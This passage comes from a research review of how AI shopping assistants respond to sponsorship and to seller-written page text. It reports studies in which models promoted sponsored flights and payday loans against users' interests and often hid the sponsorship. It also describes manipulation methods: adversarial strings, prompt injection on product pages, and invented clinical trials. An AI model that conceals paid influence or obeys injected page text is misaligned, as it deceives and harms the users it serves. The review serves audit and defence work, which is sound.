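| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Ranking the models on a single measure would be misleading. Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often and almost never talked it up, but when it mentioned the flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok promoted the sponsored flight most strongly and was the most open about the sponsorship. On average, the models hid the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, and most of the newer models almost never hid the price. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

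Some of the paper's figures conflict. In the text, Claude brings up the sponsored flight in 28% and 50% of cases, well below the range in the paper's table. The paper also gives Gemini's recommendation rate for poorer users as both 27% and 0%, but only 0% is consistent with the 74% for richer users and the overall average of 37%.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49%. Reasoning before answering widened this gap by raising the rate for richer users by about 17 points and lowering it for poorer users by 9, though the second change was too small to distinguish from chance. $700 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner, which could justify the gap, but the surgeon still gets nothing for the money if the flights are otherwise equal.

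To separate concern for the user from concern for the operator's income, the researchers gave the models explicit figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

The first term is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. The second grows more negative as the extra cost takes up a larger share of the user's wealth, so β measures how much the model responds to the user's interests. The third is the commission in dollars, so γ measures how much the model responds to the operator's interests. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. A model trying to maximise the site's income would be expected to respond more consistently, although models that already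 chose the sponsor nearly every time had little room to respond.

### Is this only obedience?

The travel blog View from the Wing objected that the models in the experiment were following instructions, as they should, and that the experiment doesn't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering anyone. It also pointed out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. The first objection is right about what the study can establish, because Wu and colleagues wrote the instruction themselves and their results don't show that any real booking site uses one like it.

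But obedience to the operator doesn't fully explain these promotions. In a third experiment, the prompt encouraged models to promote payday lenders to a user in financial trouble when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". A model that followed this condition had little reason to suggest a very expensive loan. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of cases, while the other nine models tested did so in at least 60%. When the same condition applied to paid study services, every model solved the user's maths problem itself, which made the service unnecessary. Grok 4.1 Fast still advertised one in 47% of answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, while the GPT-5 models never did.

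Models also didn't reliably follow instructions that favoured the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even after the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. The experiment doesn't establish why, but any mention of whose interests to serve may have drawn attention to the sponsorship.

Li cites two experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, with 2,012 participants, in which people chose e-books randomly selected for sponsorship substantially more often when a chatbot actively persuaded them than when the books had ordinary search placement. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, there was no significant evidence that the persuaded group valued its books less.

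### The replication

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The replication used 100 trials per model and experiment, far fewer than the original, and didn't include the Grok, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or GPT-5 models, so it can't confirm most of the rates in the table above.

The general pattern held for the open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten did so more often for richer users. Models promoted payday lenders even more often. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

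GPT-3.5 also responded to wealth and commission much as the original study suggests. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7.

Maier and colleagues present their estimate of α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, as an especially close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers probably aren't in the same units. Every α in the original table lies between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of 0, which as log-odds would mean an even chance of recommending the sponsor. These values make sense only as probabilities. The replication's 0.81 is in log-odds and converts to a probability of 69%, compared with 86% in the original. For GPT-4o, the replication measured a 45% rate of sponsored recommendations. Maier and colleagues compare this with 71%, which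 they get by treating the original α as log-odds, and suggest that OpenAI has changed the model since the original study.

The replication also shows how much these rates depend on the judge, the model that classifies which flight each answer recommends. On the same 1,000 answers, the sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with an open OpenAI model and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. In an early version, a length limit cut off the judge's output before the verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7%. Results differed even more for disclosure, with hidden sponsorship found in 5% of the answers by the open model and 33% by GPT-4o, so the disclosure column above is weaker evidence than the recommendation column.

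### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions to the user's message. This table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Addition to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
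| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table may have done little, despite the paper's title. Nobody tested a request for a table alone. The last addition also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar instruction without a table had already removed most of the effect. The table accounts for at most the last 1.4 points with the open models and the last 6.5 with OpenAI's.

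The sponsor has the most influence when the user doesn't say how to choose between products. This agrees with the ACES experiments, in which agents followed a stated budget or brand much more reliably than they found the better of two near-identical products. It's easy to give a criterion for a flight, but someone who wants "a good coffee machine" would first have to work out what that means. A table also can't include machines that the assistant never retrieved.

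### Why a "Sponsored" label can have the opposite effect

In ACES, a "Sponsored" tag made products less likely to be chosen. This is compatible with the flight experiments, because a model can avoid advertised products in general and still promote them when its operator asks. The tag is information about the product. It shows that the seller paid for attention, and a careful shopper might discount that. The line in the system prompt is a request from the company the agent is working for. Developers train models to give such requests special weight, which Maier and colleagues see as the reason a mild hint in the system prompt works.

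If this explanation is right, the penalty for the label should depend on whom the agent is shopping for. Wadi and Ma tested this in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) by changing the agent's role in the system prompt. According to the summary by Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues in *Ads for Agents* (2026), the penalty weakened when the prompt named a booking platform as the agent's principal (the party it acts for), even without an instruction to favour sponsored products. The penalty only weakened, so the result doesn't imply that agents for booking sites seek out sponsored products.

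In real shops, a sponsored label usually comes with a better position, and the effect of the position can easily outweigh that of the label. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort in a mock shop where one product was verifiably best for the user. The agent bought that product in all 60 trials without commercial steering, but in only 38 (63%) with sponsored placement. When the shop ranked favoured products higher, the agent bought the best product 75% of the time.

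*SovereignPA-Bench* (Dylan Zongmin Liu, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The platform moved a more expensive option to the top of the results and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you", but this shifted the choices of 17 open models only slightly. The user's standing instructions told the agents to take the cheapest option that met the requirements, which limited how much the promotion could influence their choices, as in the replication's flight test.

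### Advertising in the assistants people use

Google put ads in AI answers before OpenAI did. According to Maier and colleagues, it extended ads in AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. In mid-January 2026, however, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

Two days after that statement, on January 16, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the test began in February. By late June it covered logged-in adults in the United States and Canada on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, the company does not show ads to Plus, Pro or Business subscribers or to accounts it identifies as belonging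 to minors. It matches ads to the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, to selected signals from the rest of their ChatGPT use, according to the same page.

ChatGPT's ads appear in labelled slots at the bottom of an answer, outside the generated text, according to The Current's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Are advertisers ready to leap in?*. OpenAI states that ChatGPT generates its answers independently of the ads. Wu and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which the sponsorship was in the model's instructions. ChatGPT's arrangement may change, since OpenAI also plans to test more conversational ads, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

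Outsiders can check where the ads appear. Pouryousef and colleagues report that a 2026 audit by Lurie and colleagues found the ads below the response and separate from it. Checking that the answers are independent of the ads is much harder. Comparing free accounts with paid ones won't settle it, because the plans may run different models. Testing through the programming interface won't settle it either, because its users see no ads.

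An auditor could instead follow a brand before and after it starts advertising. Suppose a coffee brand appears in 30% of answers before its campaign and 36% afterwards, while similar brands that don't advertise go from 30% to 34%. The campaign's apparent effect is:

(36 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 2 percentage points

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the auditor would need about 16,500 independent answers for each of the four figures. For a five-point effect, about 2,600 would be enough. Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that OpenAI had sold influence over its answers, because a brand that buys ads in ChatGPT is probably also getting itself mentioned on the web pages that ChatGPT retrieves. A finding of no effect would apply only to the brands and period tested.

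OpenAI's assurance also covers only its own product. A travel site that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model writes its own system prompt and earns its own commissions. Yao Liu (2026) argues in *TourMart* that no one can currently measure whether a given travel assistant of this kind favours the hotels and airlines that pay it more. Without the operator's cooperation, an auditor would need to know both the prompt and the commission rates.

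Paid content can also arrive through the tools that an agent calls, without the developer or the operator arranging it. Pouryousef and colleagues examined public servers that supply agents with tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, they found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Even when an ad is labeled, the model receives the label as text and may leave it out of its answer. The agent could then recommend a paid product without being instructed to and without any sign that someone had paid.

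## How text on a product page changes its rank

A seller can also influence an assistant without paying anyone, by changing the text of its own product page. Researchers have tested strings of characters meaningless to a reader, instructions addressed to the model, and sales copy ranging from an ordinary description to an invented clinical trial. Some changes moved a product several places in the ranking, while others had almost no effect.

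### Text compared with name and position

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, separated the effect of a page's text from the effects of the product's name and its position in the model's input. They collected manufacturers' own pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each. A separate language model then rewrote every page to fit every other product of its kind, which gave 64 combinations of name and text for each kind. The researchers gave the tested model eight random combinations at a time, in random order, and had it rank them. They did this 80 times for each kind of product.

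For each factor they calculated an F-statistic, which is the variation in rank between groups divided by the variation within them. If a model ranked products only by their text, products with the same text would rank about equally, and grouping the results by text would give a large F. Grouping them by name would give an F close to 1, meaning the name made no difference.

The models differed greatly in which factor mattered most, so one model's response to wording is a poor guide to another's. In one category, the text from the page of CHUWI, a computer maker, ranked badly under almost every product's name. Because that text included the product's specifications, the experiment can't show how much of the low ranking was due to the wording.

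### Strings that mean nothing to a reader

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, showed that adding a meaningless string to a product's catalogue entry could move the product from unlisted to the top of a model's recommendations. They gave Llama 2, an old model from Meta, a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. One machine cost $199 and almost never appeared in the answer. They added a string to its entry and used a program to change the string piece by piece to make the model more likely to list that machine first. The program needs the model's internal weights, which Meta had published.

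After 100 rounds of changes to a string of text on its product page, the $199 coffee machine came first. In most of 200 evaluations, the finished string moved it from unlisted to first place. One of Llama 2's answers described the machine as relatively inexpensive, although the catalogue included coffee makers for $29 and $59. The same answer ranked a $349 machine third, so Llama 2 may have been a poor judge of affordability even without the string.

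These trials all used the same catalogue order. When the researchers shuffled it, the string raised the machine's rank in only about 40% of evaluations and made no difference in nearly all the others. They also tested an $89 machine that normally came second. Its string moved it to first when the order was fixed, but lowered the machine's rank about as often as it raised it when the order was shuffled. Strings worked better when the program also shuffled the catalogue while searching for them.

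Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested whether such strings still work when the shop's prompt differs from the one the program searched with. They compared 15 ways of changing a description on 729 targets, mostly products, and used ten random orders for each. Their measure is the number of places gained divided by the largest possible move:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of products − 1)

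A gain of 0.1 in a list of ten is therefore 0.9 places. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the method that Kumar and Lakkaraju used gained 0.013, or about a tenth of a place. The test covered only 30 products, but they came from a dataset released with the original method. Two related methods gained 0.026 and 0.031.

The way researchers run the test can affect the measured gain more than the string does. Nimase and colleagues scored strings from one of the related methods with two evaluation programs. The average gain was 0.25 with that method's own program and 0.05 with theirs. The two programs format the prompt, list the products and word the question differently, and their program also takes the median over ten product orderings, so it's unclear which difference mattered. A seller normally wouldn't know a shop's exact prompt, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

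### Instructions addressed to the model

A shopping assistant receives the user's request, the operator's instructions and the retrieved pages as one text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts to obey. A seller can exploit this by putting an instruction to the assistant on a product page, a technique researchers call prompt injection.

Pfrommer and colleagues had a language model write text to raise a product's rank, check how the product ranked, and try again. This reliably promoted products that had ranked low, and the text also worked on the online models of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. Shoppers can't tell from the answer that this has happened, because they don't know how the products would have ranked without the added text. An auditor would need to compare the ranking with one produced from a clean copy of the page.

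Newer models often resist obvious manipulation, at least when warned about it. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 kinds of manipulative text, including direct instructions, invented reviews and fake awards, on 200 product listings. It told the ranking models to mark down descriptions that looked manipulative. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attempts, and those listings tended to fall in rank. With GPT-5, listings full of superlatives and guarantees dropped about four places out of ten. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were less strict.

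Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* that such text can mislead even capable models when the products are close in quality. In their shopping test, one product met all of the user's requirements and each rival missed one. The researchers then gave one of the worse products an added piece of text, such as an instruction, a false claim to a prestigious brand, a sales figure or a flash-sale notice. Across shopping and two other kinds of task, models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the altered option, although they could identify the best one. The added text therefore led the models to a worse choice for the user, which a change in rank alone would not show.

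### Sales copy and invented evidence

Sales copy is harder to classify as manipulation, because every shop uses it. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos et al., 2025) tested common marketing techniques on products such as coffee machines, cameras and books. *Incumbent Advantage* tested similar copy on skincare and found that appeals to authority and to the approval of other buyers changed what models recommended.

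The skincare experiment compared an invented brand with a real one that had identical specifications. The researchers gave the invented brand persuasive copy and left the real brand's description neutral. Without the copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. The table shows how often it won with each kind of copy.

| Copy added to the invented brand | Overall | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
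| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 73.3% | 69% | 99% | 55% |
| Social proof, such as testimonials | 50.7% | 69% | 81% | 7% |
| Anchoring | 12.9% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Scarcity | 11.6% | 32% | 1% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 9.6% | 25% | 2% | 0% |

Copy that looked like evidence often raised a product's rank, while sales pressure had little effect except on GPT-4o-mini. The clinical trials it cited were invented, with sample sizes and significance levels, and the models had no information beyond the listings. Real trials would have been a good reason to choose the product, so the models' error was in treating the seller's claims as true rather than in responding to its style.

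Bolder claims didn't always work better. With subtle, moderate and aggressive versions of the authority copy, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 15%, 69% and 93% of the time, and Gemini chose it 12%, 99% and 100% of the time. Claude's rate rose from 14% to 55%, then fell to 9% with the aggressive version, which it may have treated as less credible. Adding testimonials to the moderate version also lowered Claude's rate, from 55% to 21%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 69% to 91%.

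The researchers converted the effect of the authority copy into the rating advantage that would have produced the same result. In their earlier experiment, an invented brand won 64.3% of the time with a 0.1-star advantage and 76.7% at the next level, which the paper's figures imply was 0.2 stars. The authority copy's 73.3% falls between the two:

0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

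By the same method, the copy had the same effect as a 15.3% discount or 1.9 times as many reviews. But these averages describe none of the models well. GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time when it had only a 0.1-star advantage, so the moderate authority copy had less effect on that model than 0.1 stars. For Claude, the invented trial had more effect than any rating advantage tested, since none led it to choose the invented brand more than about 42.5% of the time.

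### When every rival makes the same claim

If citing an invented trial wins sales, other sellers have a reason to do the same. The last experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* listed one real brand with nine fictional ones and varied how many of the fictional brands used authority copy, which the real brand never used.

| Invented brands using the copy | Real brand's share | Average share of each brand using the copy |
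| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Invented brands without the copy received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, so the final column is the real brand's lost share divided by the number of brands using the copy. The first brand to use it gained 80 percentage points, but when all nine used it, each gained less than one point.

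The researchers attribute the real brand's recovery to the claim no longer distinguishing one product from another, which leads the models to default to the familiar brand. That explanation fits the case with nine invented brands better than the case with three. If a clinical trial is a reason to prefer a product, three products with trials should each beat a real brand without one, yet the real brand took 55% of the recommendations. The models may have favored a product because it stood out, or they may have discounted the claims when several listings made similar ones. GPT-4o-mini was the slowest to return to the real brand, giving it only 22% of recommendations when three rivals used the copy.

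The paper compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is inexact because the nine invented brands had no sales to lose when no brand used authority copy, so they end up very slightly better off if the copy costs nothing. The clearest losers are shoppers, who now have to read nine invented trials, and any honest new brand that refuses to use such copy.

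In a small test, the researchers added a search step before the choice. The authority copy barely affected which products the search retrieved, but when all ten products reached the model, it chose a single invented brand with the copy 81% of the time. So an invented trial mainly helps a product that the search would have retrieved anyway.

### Rewriting a page without inventing anything

Allouah and colleagues tested a milder intervention in ACES, their mock store. In each of the eight product categories, they picked one product at random from those that the shopping agent sometimes bought. They gave another model the results page, a list of the product's features and every competitor's share of the purchases. They told this model to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The shopping agent made 200 choices before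 the change and 200 after, with the products in the same shuffled positions both times.

The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other six, the gain ranged from 9.0 points (iPhone covers with Claude, toothpaste with Gemini) to 23.6 points (iPhone covers with Gemini). Those six account for nearly all of the average gain. If every combination counts equally, the other 18 gained only about half a point on average.

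Some real effects may have gone undetected among those 18. With 200 choices before and after, a product that starts with 12.5% to 25% of purchases has to gain roughly six to nine percentage points before the result can be distinguished from chance. The largest gains are probably also partly luck, because the experiment tried only one rewrite for each combination.

*The Popular Get More Popular* found almost no effect from rewriting alone. GPT-5.5 wrote three versions of each target page. One put the decisive information first and used headings and lists, one improved the flow, and one adopted an authoritative tone. The researchers kept a rewrite only if its numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original, and another model found no fact added or removed. On average, the rewrites raised the page by 0.022 places out of five. The margin of error runs from −0.001 to 0.049, so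 the experiment rules out an average gain of more than about a twentieth of a place. Using the page's true brand and product names instead of invented ones raised it about 20 times as much as rewriting did.

Bagga and colleagues found larger gains with 2025 models. They took real requests for durable products from an online forum, rewrote them as messages to a shopping assistant, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of these requests, a model rewrote one randomly chosen listing to make language models rank it higher while keeping it factual. The table shows the average number of places the rewritten listing rose among the ten, with rewriting models in rows and ranking models in columns.

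| Rewritten by | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.35 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |

A seller who used GPT-5 gained about half a place on average, and one who used the older GPT-4o-mini lost about a third of a place. Longer descriptions didn't do noticeably better, and bulleted lists explained little of the difference.

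The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the listings in 15 styles, most of which lowered the listings' rank. Advertising language lowered a listing by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model, and cutting the description to a single sentence lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9. Adding a list of questions and answers made almost no difference. The ranking prompt asked the models to identify misleading or manipulative listings, so part of the penalty for advertising language may come from that instruction.

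An automated search for better rewriting instructions improved 10 of the 11 styles that had lowered listings on average. Five now raised listings slightly, and the other five lowered them less than before. The searches began from very different styles but produced similar advice to keep to the facts, match the words buyers use, and make the description easy to scan. The best of the resulting instructions raised listings by only about 0.3 places on average when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting. GPT-5 gained nearly twice that with a single plain sentence of instruction, so the choice of rewriting model seems to have mattered more than the instructions.

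### Why some rewrites work and others don't

The ranking experiments are easier to compare as a share of the largest possible move, the measure that Nimase and colleagues use.

| Change to the text | Ranking models | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningless strings (Nimase and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| Better flow, simpler language or technical terms (Nimase and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | at most 2% |
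| Added statistics, citations or quotes (Nimase and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% to 10.5% |
| Plain rewrite by GPT-5 (Bagga and colleagues) | five models from 2025 | 6.2% |
| Advertising style by GPT-4.1 (Bagga and colleagues) | the same five models | −20% |
| Rewrites with the same facts and similar length (*The Popular Get More Popular*) | four models, including GPT-5.5 | 0.6% |

One explanation is that a product's rank depends on the claims in its description rather than the wording. *The Popular Get More Popular* draws this contrast with the invented trials in the skincare study. The explanation also fits the results from Llama 3.1 8B, where smoother or simpler language barely changed a product's rank, but added statistics, citations and quotes raised it by most of a place in a list of ten. The model that added them was given only the description, so it presumably made many of them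 up.

But invention can't explain the whole effect on rank, because the rewriting models in the ACES experiment and in the tests by Bagga and colleagues were told to stay truthful. They may not have obeyed perfectly. Volunteers checked 100 of the rewrites that Bagga and colleagues generated with one of the improved instructions, and scored them 91 out of 100 on average for faithfulness to the original. *The Popular Get More Popular* discarded any rewrite that failed its check.

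A truthful rewrite can also give the ranking model new information. In ACES, the agent saw only a short description on a results page, while the rewriting model had a list of the product's features. If an iPhone cover's description doesn't mention that it works with wireless charging, adding this gives the agent a true reason to buy it. The Italian study used full product pages from companies' own sites and didn't allow new facts, so the rewrites added no information. The results fit the idea that changing the text helps when it gives the model a new reason to choose the product, whether or not the reason is true.

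The effect of a page's text also depends on the competing products, as the effect of brand names did. In the skincare test, the products otherwise tied, so a single claim could decide the ranking. In the Italian study, the products differed, so a small improvement in wording would rarely lift a page past a rival. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same page a new true fact, a new false one or only new wording, and ranking each version against both identical and different products. None of these studies made all of these comparisons.

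The age of the model probably matters too. Rewriting a description in an authoritative tone gained 8.3% of the possible move on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8% on GPT-4o-mini, but only about half a percent on the recent models in *The Popular Get More Popular*. In tests by Bagga and colleagues, it lowered a listing by an average of 0.6 places out of ten, and by 1.4 places with GPT-5. Newer models may have learned to discount confident language, but the evidence is hard to interpret because the studies also differ in who wrote the text, whether anyone checked the facts, and whether the prompt warned about manipulation.

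Small models from 2024 also differed from one another. A rewrite that combined all the styles gained 28% on Mistral 7B but only 8% on GPT-4o-mini. The largest gains on Llama 3.1 8B, about 18%, came from a method adapted from Pfrommer and colleagues, in which a model writes a text, receives its rank, and tries again. The same writing model gained only 5% with a single attempt and no feedback. The successful texts read like product copy, which suggests that trial and error can find persuasive claims as well as instructions.

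### Text written by models

Many sellers now have a language model write their product descriptions, and models may be more likely to recommend products described this way. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products from an online shop. GPT-4 first reduced each human-written description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from the list and the product's title. The study gave five models both descriptions of each product, in both orders, and each model had to recommend one.

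The models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, on average, while human raters chose it 36% of the time. For descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 66% and 29%. The study uses the human raters as its standard of quality, since a preference shared by people could mean that GPT-4's text was better written. Only about six of the study's 13 participants rated the products, so the human figures are rough.

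The true preference may be even stronger than 89%, because some models favour whichever description comes first. Suppose a model picks the first description in 80% of comparisons without considering its content, and picks the model-written one 90% of the time in the rest. Because each pair appears in both orders, the measured preference is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

Sales language doesn't seem to explain the preference. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with a partly different set of models, used two prompts to generate descriptions. The first called for text that would attract buyers, and the second left out that instruction because it had led to exaggerated copy. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second.

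The result is still weak evidence about competition between different products. Both descriptions were of the same item, so even a slight preference could have produced a large majority. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, where five different products competed, having its page rewritten by GPT-5.5 raised a product's rank by only 0.02 places. The original pages may also have been partly written by models, which would make any preference harder to detect.

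Newer ranking models also don't always prefer model-written text. In tests by Bagga and colleagues, rewriting Amazon listings with GPT-4o-mini lowered their rank with all five ranking models. The original listings dated from 2023 or earlier, so sellers probably wrote most of them without a model's help.

In the same tests, GPT-5 favoured its own writing, but Claude showed no sign of doing so. GPT-5 ranked its own rewrites 0.61 places higher than Claude's, while the three ranking models from other companies ranked Claude's about 0.2 places higher than GPT-5's, a difference of about 0.8 places. Claude ranked its own rewrites only 0.07 places higher than GPT-5's, a smaller gap than in the rankings from those three models.

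## Whether laboratory tests describe the assistants people use

Most research on brand preference doesn't test the assistants that shoppers use. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, researchers usually write their own questions and send them to a model through its API, the interface for programmers. Someone who asks ChatGPT about coffee machines gets an answer from a larger system built around a model. An effect measured through the API may differ in size in that system, or not appear at all.

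### What the company adds to the model

An auditor who uses an API chooses the model by name, writes the instructions and decides whether the model can search the web. The auditor can also supply ten product listings and know that the model received no others.

On a consumer website, the company writes the system prompt, decides when the assistant searches, and chooses which catalogue data it receives. The system prompt probably explains why, in experiments by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o's preference for its own name disappeared when the model was accessed through the API. If the user has an account, saved memories may also shape the answer, but an API test normally includes no memories unless the auditor writes some.

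Auditors may not know which model they are testing. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out visitors the model's name. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered GPT-5.6 Luna. They couldn't verify this, and models can misidentify themselves.

### The same questions on the website and through the API

In their audit of September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent their 117 shopping questions to the OpenAI and Google APIs. The questions come from two public collections of chatbot conversations, have a median length of eight words and keep their original spelling. The researchers ran each question three times under five conditions (two websites, two APIs and Google Search), and 1,536 of the 1,755 requests produced a response. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google Search, where the researchers recovered an AI Overview for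 only 134 of 351 requests.

The researchers' software sent each question to the website, captured the answer, and then sent the same question to the API, typically within a fifth of a second. This left little time for the search results to change. The API models could also search the web, and the researchers chose versions close to those that logged-out visitors seemed to get.

They then compared the websites that each answer cited. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap, calculated here on sites instead of products.

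| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer website and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Consumer website, same question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, same question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The right comparison for the 12.0% is the overlap between repeats, not 100%, because even repeats on ChatGPT's website shared only 26.0% of their sources. If the website and the API worked in the same way, they would overlap about as much as repeats do. For both companies, the overlap between website and API was roughly half the lower of the two repeat figures, even though the repeats were hours apart and the website and API requests only moments apart. The website and the API therefore use different sources.

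The types of source also differed. ChatGPT's website more often cited technology publishers such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while its API more often cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus. That could matter for a brand audit because manufacturers praise their own products. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit.

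However, the paper's results compare the websites and APIs only on the sources they cite, not on the products they recommend. Two answers can cite different review sites and still recommend the same phone, so the study is strong evidence that an API test misrepresents the sources users see, but only indirect evidence that it misrepresents the brands they are recommended. The study also can't show why the sources differ, because the website may have used a different model or settings.

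The researchers compared recommendations among the three consumer products. Of 836 answers, 700 recommended a product or brand. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of its recommendations, while the other two did so in 7% or less of theirs. A language model marked the answers, and its agreement with human annotators on whether an answer stated such a preference was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Marking errors are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

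Each assistant's style also varied somewhat when a question was repeated. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in some but not all of its three answers to 21% of the questions. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant, some answers called a product the best and others didn't. The recommended products changed between repeats too, most of all for ChatGPT.

Testing the website doesn't capture every user's experience. The researchers didn't log in, so their results exclude the effect of memory and may come from a weaker model than subscribers get. All requests came from the Netherlands, although most of the questions were in English. The people who originally wrote the questions were more interested in technology than the general public is, and the researchers left out very specific questions. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years and asks for a quiet coffee machine under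 $150 could get quite different advice from what the researchers recorded.

### How long a result stays true

A model update can make an audit out of date. When Google's 2025 update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferred row in ACES, the coefficient for the top row, b, changed from −0.071 in the preview version to 0.586 in the official release, as Allouah and colleagues report. If all eight products were identical, the top row's share of purchases would be:

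exp(b) / [exp(b) + 1]

This gives 48% for the preview version, which is close to neutral, and 64% for the official one. The main change was a new, clear preference for the top row.

The shares of individual products changed even more. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, and the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The researchers had not changed the products, so an audit of the preview version would have identified the wrong favourite.

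A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the full experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave very similar results both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659. By the same formula, the top row's share rose from 59% to 66%. These coefficients come from a fuller regression than the one above, so they don't match the earlier figures. The experiment doesn't show what caused the rise. An auditor therefore has to record the date as well as the model's name, and repeat the test before relying on an old result.

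Models from the same company can also disagree at the same point in time. In October 2026, a writer for Search Engine Journal tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on listings from the catalogue of Shopify, which provides software for online shops and had just opened the catalogue to AI agents. The writer saved the top 20 results for each of six searches, such as "coffee beans" and "yoga mat", and asked every model to choose one product to buy from each set. Each model made 50 choices per search, with no information about the shopper beyond the search words.

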